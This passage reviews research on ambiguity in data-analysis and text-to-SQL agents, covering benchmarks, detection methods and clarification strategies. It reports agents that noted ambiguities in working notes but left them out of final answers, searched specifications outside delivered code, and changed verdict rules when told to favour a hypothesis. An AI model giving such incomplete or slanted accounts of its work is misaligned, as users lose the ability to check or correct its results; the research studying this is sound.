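In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents reveal a choice. They started with 51 tasks that require an agent to train a model to predict one column of a table. They renamed that column `val_1` or `val_2`, and gave the other name to an artificial column with the same distribution of values. They then asked agents only to predict "value". They tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

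The agents predicted the wrong column in 39% to 63% of the tasks, depending on the model. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so this error rate is unsurprising. But at most 4% of final answers flagged the ambiguity in a way that let the user correct it. In some runs, the agent's working notes mentioned the two possible columns but the final answer left them out.

In another 61 tasks, the researchers removed the description of how they would score the predictions. Between 16% and 62% of runs then failed silently, but only 5% to 18% of runs optimised a plausible but unintended measure. The other silent failures were nearly empty answers, such as the same prediction for every row.

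These figures are weak evidence of how often agents misread real requests, because columns called `val_1` and `val_2` lack the hints that a name like `paid_date` gives. Agents probably do leave known ambiguities out of their final answers to real requests too, since nothing in the tasks prevented them from mentioning the ambiguities.

### Do a written report and the code reveal the choices?

An agent that writes a full report has room to explain its choices. Balaji and colleagues tested how well reports document such choices, using 204 of the soccer analyses that Bertran and colleagues had generated with Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with the scripts of 19 human teams from the original study. They used language models to extract every decision from the code and check whether it appeared in the accompanying report.

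The AI reports alone revealed about 64% of the decisions in the code, and the human reports about 53%. By a separate measure, 7% to 9% of decisions appeared in the code and nowhere in the report. Balaji and colleagues do not reconcile these figures. One likely explanation is that a report can mention a choice too vaguely for a reader to identify it without the code. The 7% to 9% figure is also uncertain, because it roughly doubled when a different model did the reading. The reports therefore leave out between about 7% and 47% of decisions. On this evidence, the agents' reports were no worse than those of the human teams.

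An agent can also state a choice in its report without mentioning the alternatives. If the shop's agent writes "the average completed order was 45", the manager learns which orders it used, but not that the figure would be 35 by payment date.

An analysis's original code can show some of the choices that its written description leaves out. Alizadeh and colleagues had two agents, Claude Code and Codex, try to reproduce 72 published results from a 2014 article on immigration. Given the original code, both agents reproduced the published figures exactly. Without the code, but with a description of the models and the published results, Claude Code matched 17% of the odds ratios and Codex 58%. The article and its supplement had left out four decisions about which respondents to include and how to classify them. One was how to treat 999,996, the value that meant "no answer" in a question about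 income. Different reasonable guesses changed the number of respondents by up to about 1,000, and only the original code showed which choices the article had used.

But the final script may leave out analyses that the agent tried and dropped. Balaji and colleagues found agents that searched through alternative specifications outside the code they delivered. Choices made by omission also don't appear in the script, just as they don't appear in a single query.

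Kolli and colleagues used complete logs of the agent's actions to examine 30 answers that Thumbtack's stronger configuration gave to finance questions. All 30 looked finished and plausible, yet 15 relied on a table other than the company's official source. In one comparison of first-quarter revenue with the year before, the totals were within about 0.3% of the expert's figures although the agent had used the wrong table. The agent had also skipped the required breakdown into the number of projects and the revenue per project, which was needed to explain why revenue had changed. A reader who sees totals this close to correct has no reason to open the log.

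An agent can also make an unstated choice when it draws a conclusion from its estimates. When Claude Code declared support for the immigration hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, its estimates had barely changed, but its rule for turning them into a verdict had. With neutral instructions, 10 of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule that the agent had written down in advance, such as requiring four of six effects to be negative and significant. When the agent was told to favour the hypothesis, only 2 did. Someone who checked every coefficient but not the plan would have missed this change.

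### What repeating the analysis reveals

Running the same request several times can expose hidden choices cheaply. Gao and Xiao ran 150 agents through three stages each for $1,558 in total, or about $3.50 per agent per stage. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that results differed between runs with identical settings. It recommends doing many runs and using models from at least two providers, although it tested only one task, with code written in a single attempt.

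Repetition shows only the choices on which a model varies. If a model takes a particular option with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent runs all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

When Gao and Xiao gave the trading data to 35 Codex agents, 34 measured volume in shares. If each run has a 1 in 35 chance of measuring it in dollars, there is a 92% chance that none of three runs will do so, and a user would need about 80 runs for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. Someone who ran Codex a few times would therefore probably see volume falling each time and might well conclude the answer was settled.

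Running a second model helps reveal unstated choices when it tends to choose differently from the first. Only 60 of the 150 Claude agents counted shares, so running Claude as well as Codex would quickly have exposed that choice. On a question about market efficiency, 87% of the agents using Anthropic's Sonnet model chose one family of measures, while every agent using its Opus model chose another. Fifty runs of Opus alone would not have shown that there was a choice to make.

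Models can also tend toward the same choice, as ABISS found for the readings of ambiguous questions. All 150 Claude agents fitted a trend line to the trading data, and none used the method based on relative changes that 58% of the human teams in the comparable study had used. The instructions may have encouraged this by asking for an average change per year. In the immigration study, Claude Code ran three times as many model specifications as the human teams, but only 10% of its runs and 5% of Codex's included Eastern Europe, compared with 25% of the human teams.

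When several agents agree after seeing one another's work, their agreement is not a sign that the answer is robust. Gao and Xiao's agents first received written reviews from other AI agents, which barely changed the spread of their results. They then read the five top-rated reports, and the spread shrank by 80% to 99% within the measures on which they converged. Much of this was copying. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars, and neither group gave an analytical reason.

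A system can list the options and compute the result for each combination, rather than relying on repeated runs to find them. Gao and Xiao built such a system for the ten published studies. One agent lists the options, another rejects the unsound ones, a third runs the remaining combinations, and a fourth reviews the code. The cost ranged from $28 to $96 per study. For one study, the published conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the study's own definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used another definition. Readers can see from this breakdown which choice to question, which they could not from a range of estimates alone.

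A list of analysis decisions can omit ones its writers didn't think of. Balaji and colleagues compared the decisions they had extracted from the soccer analyses with a list that Bertran and colleagues had prepared for the same data. Of the decision points that agents reached most often, 60% were missing from the list, including several that came up in more than half of the analyses.

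## Detecting that a question has several readings

Before a system can ask the bookkeeper which date decides the month, it has to detect that more than one date could. This step is called ambiguity detection. A detector takes the question, the schema and any supplied knowledge, and the simplest kind returns only a label, "ambiguous" or "clear". A more useful detector also identifies the ambiguous phrases or lists the possible readings, so that the system can ask about them.

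Language models seldom check whether a question has several readings unless asked to. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025), the small model Qwen3 4B never asked for clarification or mentioned an ambiguity when given ambiguous questions with an ordinary instruction to answer. Asking models to label questions as ambiguous is only a partial remedy, since the models in ABISS missed about half of the ambiguous ones.

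### Sure of the query, wrong about the meaning

A low probability on a generated query is a poor signal that the question is ambiguous, as Liu and Erdelt (2026) explain in *Two Surfaces of Ambiguity*. The same query can be written in many ways, and the model's probability is spread over all of them. For example, a model might give 30% to each of three spellings of the query for completed orders. Each spelling has a low probability, although the model has put 90% on one meaning. Much of the probability also concerns words such as SELECT and FROM, which are the same under every reading.

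Adding up the spellings fixes the arithmetic, but the 90% describes how the model usually reads the question. The bookkeeper who wants payments still gets the wrong figure.

A model's answers can also vary because it writes unreliable SQL, even when the question has only one meaning. *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (Ziletti and D'Ambrosi, 2026) gives an example of an ambiguous question, "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?", which could refer to age now or age at diagnosis. Only the person asking can settle which is meant. If the meaning is clear but the SQL is unreliable, an expert should look at the query.

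Their method, CLUES, separates the two causes. A model writes $N$ readings of the question and then several queries for each reading. Another model rates how similar each pair of readings is, from 0 to 1, which gives a matrix $W$. With $D$ the diagonal matrix of its row sums and $\tau$ a smoothing constant, the ambiguity score is

$$K = e^{-\tau(D-W)}, \qquad \rho = \frac{K}{\mathrm{Tr}(K)}, \qquad H = -\mathrm{Tr}(\rho \log \rho).$$

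The score is close to 0 when all $N$ readings mean the same thing and reaches $\log N$ when they are all different, so three fully distinct readings of the March question would score $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. An instability score applies the same formula to the similarities among the answers, after removing the part that the readings account for.

The researchers tried this on 109 questions about patient records, with five models and four set-ups. They split both scores at the median, which gave four groups of about equal size:

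| | Low ambiguity | High ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| **Low instability** | 1.5% wrong: answer | 3.3% wrong: ask the user |
| **High instability** | 3.8% wrong: review the query | 8.9% wrong: do both |

The group with both scores high contained 48 of the 95 wrong answers. However, these error rates leave out most silent misreadings, because the study graded each answer against a single reference, which typically matched the model's default reading. An epidemiologist who meant the other age would have received a wrong figure that the study counted as right.

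### Inspecting the question or sampling the queries

In *inspection*, a model reads the question, the schema and the background knowledge and lists any ambiguities, without writing any SQL. Liu and Erdelt use a single instruction, "List every ambiguity you can identify", and ask for one clarification question per ambiguity. When they focused the instruction on the user's intent, the models reported far fewer of the choices that arise in the SQL. Ding and colleagues also give the model a list of ambiguity types with worked examples, but they tested their system on only 40 selected questions.

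For the March question, inspection has a good chance of finding the date problem, because the schema shows both `order_date` and `paid_date`. The problem with pending orders is harder to find, because the schema shows a `status` column but none of its values, so it doesn't reveal that some orders are unfinished.

*Sampling* detects ambiguity by having a model write several SQL queries for the same question and comparing either their results or their text. Suppose five of ten queries sum all of March's orders, three sum completed orders by order date and two use the payment date, giving 140, 90 and 70. Because these results differ, the system should ask the user which reading they meant.

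If all ten candidate queries sum all orders, the system gets 140 ten times and treats the question as clear. This can easily happen when a model strongly favors one reading, as nearly all the Codex agents did when they measured trading volume. Saparina and Lapata drew five and then ten separate answers from Qwen3 4B on AMBROSIA and recovered no more readings than with one.

In a version of sampling that uses less compute, Liu and Erdelt explicitly ask the model for ten different SQL interpretations in one call. They turn up the model's randomness because the ten come out nearly identical at low settings. In a second call, a model compares the candidates and writes the clarification questions.

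### Do they catch different cases?

Liu and Erdelt ran these methods on the 300 tasks of BIRD-Interact's lighter set, which contain 1,550 annotated ambiguities. The benchmark's simulated user decided whether each clarification question matched one of them. The table gives the percentage found:

| Method | Model calls | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Qwen3.5-122B | MiniMax-M2.5 | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
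| Inspection | 1 | 56.6 | 57.4 | 62.8 | 61.5 |
| Sampling, ten queries in one call | 2 | 47.2 | 52.6 | 66.0 | 59.8 |
| Sampling, ten separate calls | 11 | 47.1 | 52.6 | 64.1 | 61.7 |
| Ten inspections, pooled | 11 | not tested | 63.3 | 69.5 | 67.0 |
| Inspection plus one-call sampling | 3 | 61.4 | 66.1 | 72.4 | 70.1 |

The true figures are probably higher, because the benchmark often annotates a hidden definition twice, as a phrase in the question and as the missing knowledge entry, but counts each clarification question toward only one of them. When the researchers allowed credit for both, the share of hidden entries found rose from 20–30% to 72–86%, which would add roughly nine points to the totals.

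Their main claim is that inspection and sampling find different ambiguities. Inspection was better at finding phrases that fit several columns, catching 80% to 91% of them depending on the model, against 53% to 86% for one-call sampling. Sampling was better at finding ambiguity in the type of join, which it identified in 39% to 86% of the annotated cases, against 20% to 38% for inspection. An inner join drops rows that have no match in the other table and a left join keeps them, so an order with nothing listed in `order_items` would be counted only with a left join. Questions rarely mention joins, so the choice tends to appear only once a model has to write one.

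The breakdown supports the claim better than the totals do. The combination asks 12 to 17 questions per task before duplicates are removed, about twice as many as inspection alone, and asking more questions finds more. Ten pooled inspections, with 9 to 12 questions, came within about three points of the combination. But repeated inspection still found fewer join choices than one-call sampling on every model tested, which suggests that sampling finds some choices that inspection tends to miss. Sampling isn't better for every choice about SQL, though, since inspection was better at spotting an unstated sort direction.

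Visible differences between the sampled queries don't guarantee that the model will ask the user about them either. The queries differed over rounding in 44% of the tasks where rounding was an annotated ambiguity, but in 87% of the misses on those tasks, the model comparing the queries asked nothing about it. Ignoring decimals may be sensible, but a result from Li and colleagues is more worrying. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, asked about only 2.6 of 3.6 annotated ambiguities on average and dropped some questions it had already planned.

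Adding sampling to inspection found more ambiguities but barely increased correct answers. Liu and Erdelt gave the detected questions to an agent as hints. GLM-4.5-Air's success rate on the first request rose from 16.3% without hints to 25.7% with hints from inspection, and was 25.3% with hints from both methods. The other two models gained about one point from adding sampling. Liu and Erdelt point out that BIRD-Interact marks the extra ambiguities as non-critical, its grading often hides their effect, and the agent could ask only a few questions. Sampling might help more at a company whose totals depend on a join, but the study did not measure this.

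### Writing out the readings before translating them

Sampling mixes two tasks, because each candidate query both chooses a reading and translates it. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Disambiguate First, Parse Later*, separate them:

1. A general model writes the readings in plain English. It usually produces only the most familiar ones.
2. A second model, trained for the purpose, receives the question, the database and those readings, and adds any that are missing, or states that the list is complete.
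3. A model specialised in code translates each reading into SQL, and the system can discard readings whose queries return the same result.

Training the second model involved translating the first model's readings into queries, running them, and comparing the results with those of the benchmark's correct queries. Any correct query without a matching result showed which reading the first model had missed.

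On AmbiQT, the added step raised the share of questions for which the system found every reading from 26.0% to 53.2%. On AMBROSIA, whose ambiguities differ from those in the training data, the share rose only from 16.9% to 18.8%, though this was still higher than the 0.9% for a model asked directly for several SQL queries. Part of the shortfall came from translating the readings into SQL. Even with AMBROSIA's own human-written readings as input, the code model got every query right for only 49.0% of the questions. These were models from 2024, and current ones write SQL much better.

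IntentRL, which the same two researchers built later, learns to write the readings and queries together. If $A$ is the set of reference answers, $P$ the set of answers the model gives and $m$ the number that match, its training reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} m/|A| & \text{if the question is ambiguous} \\ m/|P| & \text{if it is clear.} \end{cases}$$

On the March question, a model that returned 140, 90, 70 and an incorrect 150 would earn the full reward, because extra answers are penalized only when the question is clear. This helps explain why IntentRL produces so many extra answers.

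IntentRL, which has 4 billion parameters, found every reading for 74.1% of AMBROSIA's 131 ambiguous test questions. Prompted GPT-5.4 did so for between 8.4% and 16.0%, depending on how much reasoning it did. Some of the gap reflects familiarity with AMBROSIA's conventions. A prompted model with 235 billion parameters trailed IntentRL by 56 points on AMBROSIA but by only 11 on AmbiQT, which neither model was trained on.

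### Looking for a reading that contradicts the first

Yin and colleagues' method, adversarial intent resolution (AIR), uses no training. It first prompts a model for the most likely reading and its confidence that no other reading is reasonable. If the confidence is below 95%, AIR passes that reading to another model call and prompts for a different one that the question also supports. It repeats the search, excluding all earlier readings, until it finds nothing new or has five. It then translates each reading into a query, runs the query, drops any reading that returns the same data as another, and writes a clarification question from those that remain.

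The first reading of "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas" applies the price to both the programs and the spas, and returns two rows. The alternative reading applies it only to the programs and returns six. The user sees both readings with their results.

The researchers compared AIR, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with IntentRL. In the schema-only condition the model receives no data, though the system still runs its queries on the full database:

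| | AIR: every reading found | AIR: precision | IntentRL: every reading found | IntentRL: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBROSIA, with data | 75.8% | 70.7% | 82.3% | 75.8% |
| AMBROSIA, schema only | 70.1% | 65.8% | 66.4% | 58.9% |
| AmbiQT, with data | 43.9% | 75.8% | 52.5% | 59.0% |
| AmbiQT, schema only | 43.6% | 74.3% | 52.7% | 54.9% |

Seven in ten of the AMBROSIA questions have only one reading, which raises both systems' scores in those rows. AIR's prompts also include examples of AMBROSIA's three kinds of ambiguity. The search for alternatives still helped. With the data in view, AIR found every reading for 75.8% of the questions, compared with 59.0% for the same Claude model when it was simply told to write several queries. AIR takes about 40 seconds per question, more than half of it on the search.

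Dropping readings that return the same data has a price. Suppose again that nobody has entered the amount of order 103:

| Reading | Result now | Result once the 50 is entered |
|---|---|---|
| All orders, by order date | 90 | 140 |
| Completed orders, by order date | 90 | 90 |
| Completed orders, by payment date | 70 | 70 |

AIR would merge the two readings that give 90 and ask only about the date. Yin and colleagues justify this by arguing that the difference wouldn't change the answer, which is true today. But if the system happens to keep the completed-orders query and the sales manager saves it, next month's report on March will be 50 too low. Comparing the text of the queries would distinguish the two readings, but it would also flag harmless differences in style. Another system, AskWise, tests readings on altered data instead.

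### Whether the right reading is among the candidates

All these methods list candidate readings, and they work only if the list includes the one the asker meant. For "What experience do I need for the open position with the greatest salary?", AIR's database had one column for minimum years of experience and another for preferred years. AIR's challenger missed the second column, so the system answered with the minimum without asking for clarification.

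A detector can also flag a question as ambiguous but miss the reading the user intended. Suppose it offers the bookkeeper "all orders" or "completed orders". Neither option mentions payments, so they pick completed orders and get 90. Letting them type their own answer would give them a chance to correct the misreading.

The most direct way to improve the odds of finding every reading is to generate more candidate queries, but this gives users more results to sort through. On AMBROSIA's 1,149 ambiguous questions, Liu and Erdelt's combined method found every reading for 13.4%, compared with 7.2% for inspection alone. The average number of distinct results rose from 2.3 to 6.9, and about four in five of the queries matched no reference. AMBROSIA also doesn't cover the choices where sampling helps most, because Saparina and Lapata left out the handling of missing values.

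Lists of whole readings also grow quickly, because each two-way choice can double their number. Naming each open point separately adds only one short question per choice. On ARCS, where many questions have several ambiguities, Hu and colleagues found that o4-mini reached the intended result in 42% of tasks when it named the points separately and 29% when it listed whole readings. Models had the most trouble spotting ambiguity in how to compute a figure, which causes many disputes about revenue.

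### False alarms

A detector that flags clear questions wastes people's time, and several of the results above don't measure how often that happens. Every BIRD-Interact task is ambiguous, so Liu and Erdelt's finding that 90% to 97% of the combined method's clarifying questions were reasonable doesn't show how often the method would interrupt someone whose question was clear. In the study of patient records, only 18 of the 548 answers in the group with high ambiguity and low instability were wrong by the reference. Asking the user about every answer in that group would have meant about 30 interruptions for each error caught.

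Some false alarms occur because models don't check the data. On ARCS, models treated "year" as an open choice when the database had tables for only 2022 and 2023. They also offered the same period in two wordings, as if the user had to choose between them.

AIR adjusts this trade-off with a threshold, the minimum confidence at which it keeps an alternative reading. On AMBROSIA, keeping every alternative gave 70.5% precision and 82.7% recall. Requiring 75% confidence raised precision to 75.9% and lowered recall by only one point. Rejecting all alternatives gave 86.2% precision and 72.2% recall. Yin and colleagues recommend a low threshold where misreadings have serious consequences, because a false alarm adds one exchange, while a miss can return a wrong figure unnoticed.

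The right threshold also depends on how common ambiguous questions are. If a share $\pi$ of questions is ambiguous, and a detector flags a share $r$ of those and a share $a$ of the clear ones, the share of its flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)a}.$$

If a detector flags 80% of ambiguous questions ($r = 0.8$) and 25% of unambiguous ones ($a = 0.25$), about 76% of its flags are correct when half of all questions are ambiguous, but only 26% are when one in ten is. Benchmark designers choose the share of ambiguous questions, $\pi$, so a company would have to estimate it from a sample of its own users' questions. People may disagree about which questions are ambiguous, as the two annotators of KaggleDBQA did.

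## Asking the user, and knowing when to stop

A thorough detector produces more questions than a user will answer. Liu and Erdelt's combined method generated more than a dozen per task. A system that asks for clarification has to decide which questions are worth the user's time, which to ask first, and when it has enough information to answer.

### Is the question worth asking?

Suppose the shop's system has narrowed the answer to the March question down to 90 or 70, and rates 90 as 60% likely. If it guesses 90, it has a 40% chance of being wrong. If a question takes the bookkeeper 30 seconds, asking is worthwhile whenever a wrong figure would be worse for them than losing 75 seconds, because 0.4 × 75 = 30. A wrong revenue figure is usually worse than that, so it is usually worth asking about a choice that changes the answer, though the harder part is finding out whether it does.

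Comparing the results of the candidate queries, as AIR does, is not enough, because a missing value, such as the amount of order 103, can make different queries return the same result.

Liang, Mei and Fan (2026), in *AskWise*, run the queries on several possible versions of the data instead. They call each possible correction of a doubtful record a repair. For every reading $i$ and repair $r$, the system can compute

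$$A(i, r) = \mathrm{Exec}(Q_i, r(D)),$$

which is the result of the query $Q_i$ on the repaired database $r(D)$. Suppose the user has already chosen the order date, and the missing amount is either 0 or 50:

| Reading | Order 103 is worth 0 | Order 103 is worth 50 |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | 90 | 140 |
| Completed orders | 90 | 90 |

AskWise asks about a choice only after running two combinations that differ only in that choice and give different answers. The 140 and the 90 in the right-hand column differ only in whether pending orders count, so that choice is worth asking about. Comparing the 140 with the 90 at the bottom left would not show which choice mattered, because both the reading and the amount differ.

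The system answers as soon as all the remaining combinations give the same figure. If the user says that only completed orders count, the answer is 90 regardless of order 103's amount, so nobody has to look it up. A system that resolved every missing value first would send people to investigate orders they mean to leave out. On 300 generated sales tasks, settling all the doubtful records before asking which reading the user meant took 2.9 questions per task, compared with 1.8 for asking the questions in the best possible order.

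A second set of 120 tasks had four open yes-or-no choices each. A system that answered without asking was wrong in 580 of 1,920 trials. One that asked about all four choices was always right, but 79% of its questions concerned choices that had no effect on the answer. AskWise was also always right, and it averaged about 0.8 questions per trial instead of four. The useful result is the smaller number of questions, because the set-up guaranteed the perfect accuracy: the simulated user told the truth and the right combination was always on the list.

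Liang and colleagues also tested how easily two queries with different meanings can return the same results on current data. They used the part of the AmbiQT benchmark in which a question fits two columns with similar names. They ran both correct queries, swapped two values in the second column, and ran the queries again. In 424 of 1,206 eligible cases (35%), two queries that had agreed now gave different results. For example, a question about songs by singers above the average age could refer to `track_name` or `composition_name`. The two queries returned identical lists of songs until two of the composition names were swapped.

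The 35% shows that equal results are poor evidence that two readings are the same, but it is not an estimate of how often this happens in companies. All 1,206 pairs agreed before the exchange, presumably because AmbiQT's makers had filled both columns with the same values, and nobody knows how closely a random exchange resembles a real correction.

The researchers also had two language models write up to four queries for each of 155 of these questions. Comparing results on both versions of the data, instead of only on the original, raised the share of correct readings that survived by 8.7 percentage points for one model and 10.0 for the other. Nearly a third of the extra queries that survived matched neither correct reading, so a user would have more wrong options to reject. The models never wrote queries for about 30% of the correct readings, and testing the candidates can't recover those.

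### Which question to ask first

In *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model writes several candidate queries with a probability for each. A program compares the queries piece by piece and turns each difference into a possible question. The system then asks the question whose answer should narrow the candidates most.

The measure of uncertainty is entropy. If $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of candidates, its entropy in bits is

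$$H(\mathcal{Y}) = -\sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} P(y) \log_2 P(y).$$

This is 0 when one candidate is certain and 1 when two are equally likely. The expected information gain of a question $X$ is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the reply $x$:

$$I(X; \mathcal{Y}) = H(\mathcal{Y}) - \sum_{x} P(x)\, H(\mathcal{Y} \mid X = x).$$

Suppose the model gives the readings behind 140, 90 and 70 the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The entropy is 1.485 bits, and two questions are available:

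| Question | Reply | Chance | Figures still possible | Entropy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do pending orders count? | Yes | 0.5 | 140 | 0 |
| | No | 0.5 | 90 or 70 | 0.971 |
| Order date or payment date? | Order date | 0.8 | 140 or 90 | 0.954 |
| | Payment date | 0.2 | 70 | 0 |

Asking about pending orders gains 1.485 − 0.5 × 0.971 = 1.00 bit. Asking about the date gains 1.485 − 0.8 × 0.954 = 0.72 bits. The system should therefore ask about pending orders first, which takes 1.5 questions on average instead of 1.8.

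The ranking depends on the probabilities. If the three readings were equally likely, each question would gain 0.92 bits. If most of the people asking were bookkeepers, and the probabilities were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, it would be better to ask about the date. But the probabilities come from the language model, which has no record of who asks questions at this shop.

After each reply, the system drops the candidates that conflict with it and rescales the probabilities of the rest. It stops when one candidate passes a set probability or when the remaining candidates no longer differ. If the user says that pending orders do not count, 90 has a probability of 0.6 and 70 has 0.4. A system that stops at 0.55 answers 90, while one that requires 0.9 goes on to ask about the date.

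Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 290 Spider questions for which the model gave no candidate a probability above 70%. Choosing clarifying questions by expected information gain produced the right result for 76.6% of them, compared with 73.4% when all replies were treated as equally likely and 70.1% when clarifying questions were chosen at random. The difference between the first and last figures is about 19 Spider questions. If every system asked until no ambiguity remained, the order of the clarifying questions would affect only how many were needed, so these differences presumably come from conversations that ended early. Qiu and colleagues say the method needs fewer clarifying questions than its rivals, but their tables compare only accuracy.

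Adding the method to four existing systems raised their scores on Spider 2.0 by about three points each. On AmbiQT's questions with similar columns, it gave the right result 59% of the time, compared with 49% for the best system that could not ask. A system that guesses between two equally good columns should be right about half the time, which fits the 49%. The 59% is low, given that the replies to the method's questions came from the benchmark's own annotations. The intended query was probably often missing from the candidates, or had a mistake elsewhere.

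A measure like this can also overlook an important clarifying question if it scores each question by how much the reply alone would narrow the answer. Suppose someone asks whether a score improved, and the database stores only a change of +5. The system doesn't know whether a higher score is better, or whether the column holds the new score minus the old or the reverse. Settling only one of these points leaves "yes" and "no" equally likely, so neither question seems useful by itself. AskWise catches this case because it checks whether changing one choice while holding the other fixed changes the answer, and here changing either one reverses it. In a test with this structure, a standard ranking method without that check used half its questions on choices that had no effect.

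Working out the best question takes computing time too. When Liang and colleagues had their system confirm that a question was the best one before asking it, it ran 0.62 more queries and asked 0.025 fewer questions per trial than when it asked at the first sign that a choice mattered. Confirming first is therefore worthwhile only if avoiding one question justifies running about 25 more queries. On a small database, saving a person's attention surely justifies that, but it may not on a company warehouse where each query takes a minute.

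### When to stop

These stopping rules work on a fixed list of candidates, which an agent in open conversation doesn't have. Li and colleagues found that such an agent tends to stop asking too early. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 171 tasks from BIRD-Interact's lighter set, which average 3.6 annotated ambiguities each, and simulated the user as that benchmark does. The agent got 22.8% of the tasks right when it had to answer in a single turn. When it could explore the database and ask questions freely, it got 74.3% right and asked 2.3 questions per task.

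The researchers then told the agent how many questions to ask. It got 64.9% right with two questions and 88.9% with ten. Most of the early questions addressed annotated ambiguities, but the later ones were mostly wasted. When told to ask ten, the agent asked an average of 4.8 questions about annotated ambiguities, 2.9 about minor details and 1.8 that the simulated user could not answer. Some of the gain may be artificial, because the simulated user's replies about minor details come from the reference query and can reveal things a real user would have no view on.

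Instructing the agent to plan its questions helped only partly. It planned an average of 4.1 questions per task but asked 3.3. After a few replies, or after finding something in the data, it often went straight to writing the query without asking the remaining questions, even though it hadn't judged them irrelevant.

PlanPool turns the plan into a list that a program keeps outside the conversation. The agent explores the database and puts its questions into a pool in order of priority. It can then ask the top question, drop one that no longer matters, or add a new one, but it cannot submit a query until the pool is empty.

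In one task, the user asks which museum artifacts need urgent care. The agent began with a list of five questions. The user's first reply was to rank the artifacts by a conservation index, so the agent dropped a question about environmental risk that no longer mattered. It then asked whether a stored column already held the index. The user said the index had to be calculated, so the agent added a question about the formula. It asked five questions in all and wrote a correct query.

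The table shows the results, in percent, for the 171 tasks (BIRD-Lite) and for 225 tasks from the full set (BIRD-Full). "Self-reflection" means the agent checks its query for unverified assumptions before submitting it. A success is grounded if the agent asked about every annotated ambiguity, and a failure is silent if it did not.

| | Right results | Grounded successes | Silent failures | Wrong after asking about everything | Questions asked |
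|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BIRD-Lite** | | | | | |
| Free agent | 74.3 | 33.9 | 17.0 | 8.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-reflection | 77.2 | 35.7 | 16.4 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| Prompted plan | 79.5 | 42.1 | 10.5 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| PlanPool | 81.3 | 49.1 | 8.2 | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| **BIRD-Full** | | | | | |
| Free agent | 67.1 | 31.6 | 19.1 | 13.8 | 2.0 |
| Self-reflection | 70.7 | 33.8 | 18.7 | 10.6 | 2.3 |
| Prompted plan | 69.8 | 45.8 | 11.1 | 19.1 | 2.9 |
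| PlanPool | 67.1 | 48.0 | 8.4 | 24.5 | 3.6 |

On BIRD-Lite, the silent failure rate was 17.0% for the free agent, 10.5% for prompted planning, and 8.2% for PlanPool, which also gave the most correct results. On a third test set, made from Spider questions, the improvements over the free agent were smaller.

On BIRD-Full, PlanPool more than halved silent failures compared with the free agent, but its share of right results was not even one percentage point higher. A wrong answer no longer counts as a silent failure once the agent has asked about everything, so PlanPool mostly reclassified wrong answers. Answering four questions instead of two hardly helps a user who still gets a wrong figure. The agent could solve all of these tasks when given the clarifications, so perhaps longer conversations gave it more replies to misapply.

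Self-reflection had the highest accuracy on BIRD-Full, at 70.7%, but Li and colleagues prefer PlanPool because self-reflection reached more than half of its right answers without asking about every ambiguity, compared with 28% for PlanPool. Those lucky guesses would be wrong for a user who meant something else, and a benchmark with one intended reading per question can't detect this. The argument is strong when users differ in what they mean, but weaker when nearly all of them mean the default. Self-reflection's lead in accuracy is also small, at about eight tasks out of 225, whereas PlanPool leads by about 32 tasks when counting only right answers that left no ambiguity unasked.

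Giving the agent the whole schema and all the stored definitions at the start did not replace asking the user questions. With that information, the agent asked only 2.0 questions per task on BIRD-Lite, and its accuracy fell to 69.6%.

### AmbiSQL and ARCS as complete systems

AmbiSQL, built by Ding and colleagues, works in front of a commercial text-to-SQL product. A language model marks the ambiguous phrases in a user's question and writes a multiple-choice question for each, with a description of the relevant columns. For a question about racing drivers born after the end of the Vietnam War who were "ranked 2", it offers 30 April 1975 and 29 March 1973 as possible end dates and lists the columns that could hold the rank. For every multiple-choice question, users can also choose "Others" to type a different reply or "Abstain" to skip an irrelevant question.

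The system then rewrites the original question to include the replies and checks the new version for ambiguity, since a reply can raise a further question. It stops when the check finds nothing more, so it can stop too early if the detector misses an ambiguity. For example, if the detector doesn't flag that some March orders are pending, AmbiSQL will settle the date and stop. The design is sensible but largely untested. Ding and colleagues showed the SQL with and without clarification side by side for their 40 selected questions, but they reported no accuracy figures.

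Alongside the ARCS benchmark, Hu and colleagues built a system that asks the user all its questions on one panel. Each ambiguous phrase gets a multiple-choice question, or a slider if it needs a number, and the user can reject any question that seems unnecessary. One of their tasks asks for the total revenue of each nation in 1995. The user chooses between revenue before and after discounts, with or without returned items, by the customer's or the supplier's nation, and by one of four dates. Four short questions cover these choices, whereas a list of complete readings would have 32 entries. The panel shows the resulting table as soon as the user chooses, so they can change a setting and compare the results.

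They compared this panel with a conversation and with a list of complete readings, using the model o4-mini and a simulated user. They estimated the user's effort by counting the words (strictly, word fragments called tokens) that the simulated user wrote, plus a tenth of those it read:

| Method | Right results | User effort |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | 42.4% | 18 |
| Conversation, no limit | 43.7% | 34 |
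| Conversation, at most five questions | 39.9% | 31 |
| Conversation, at most three questions | 39.6% | 27 |
| Conversation, at most one question | 31.5% | 20 |
| List of complete readings | 28.9% | 39 |

The panel was about as accurate as an unlimited conversation, with roughly half the effort. Eight people who regularly analyse data also tried both. On seven-point scales, they rated the panel as less effort (2.6 against 3.5) and less frustrating (2.0 against 2.9), and were about equally confident in the result (5.4 against 5.3). With eight people, these differences are only suggestive, and the ratings do not measure whether the answers were right.

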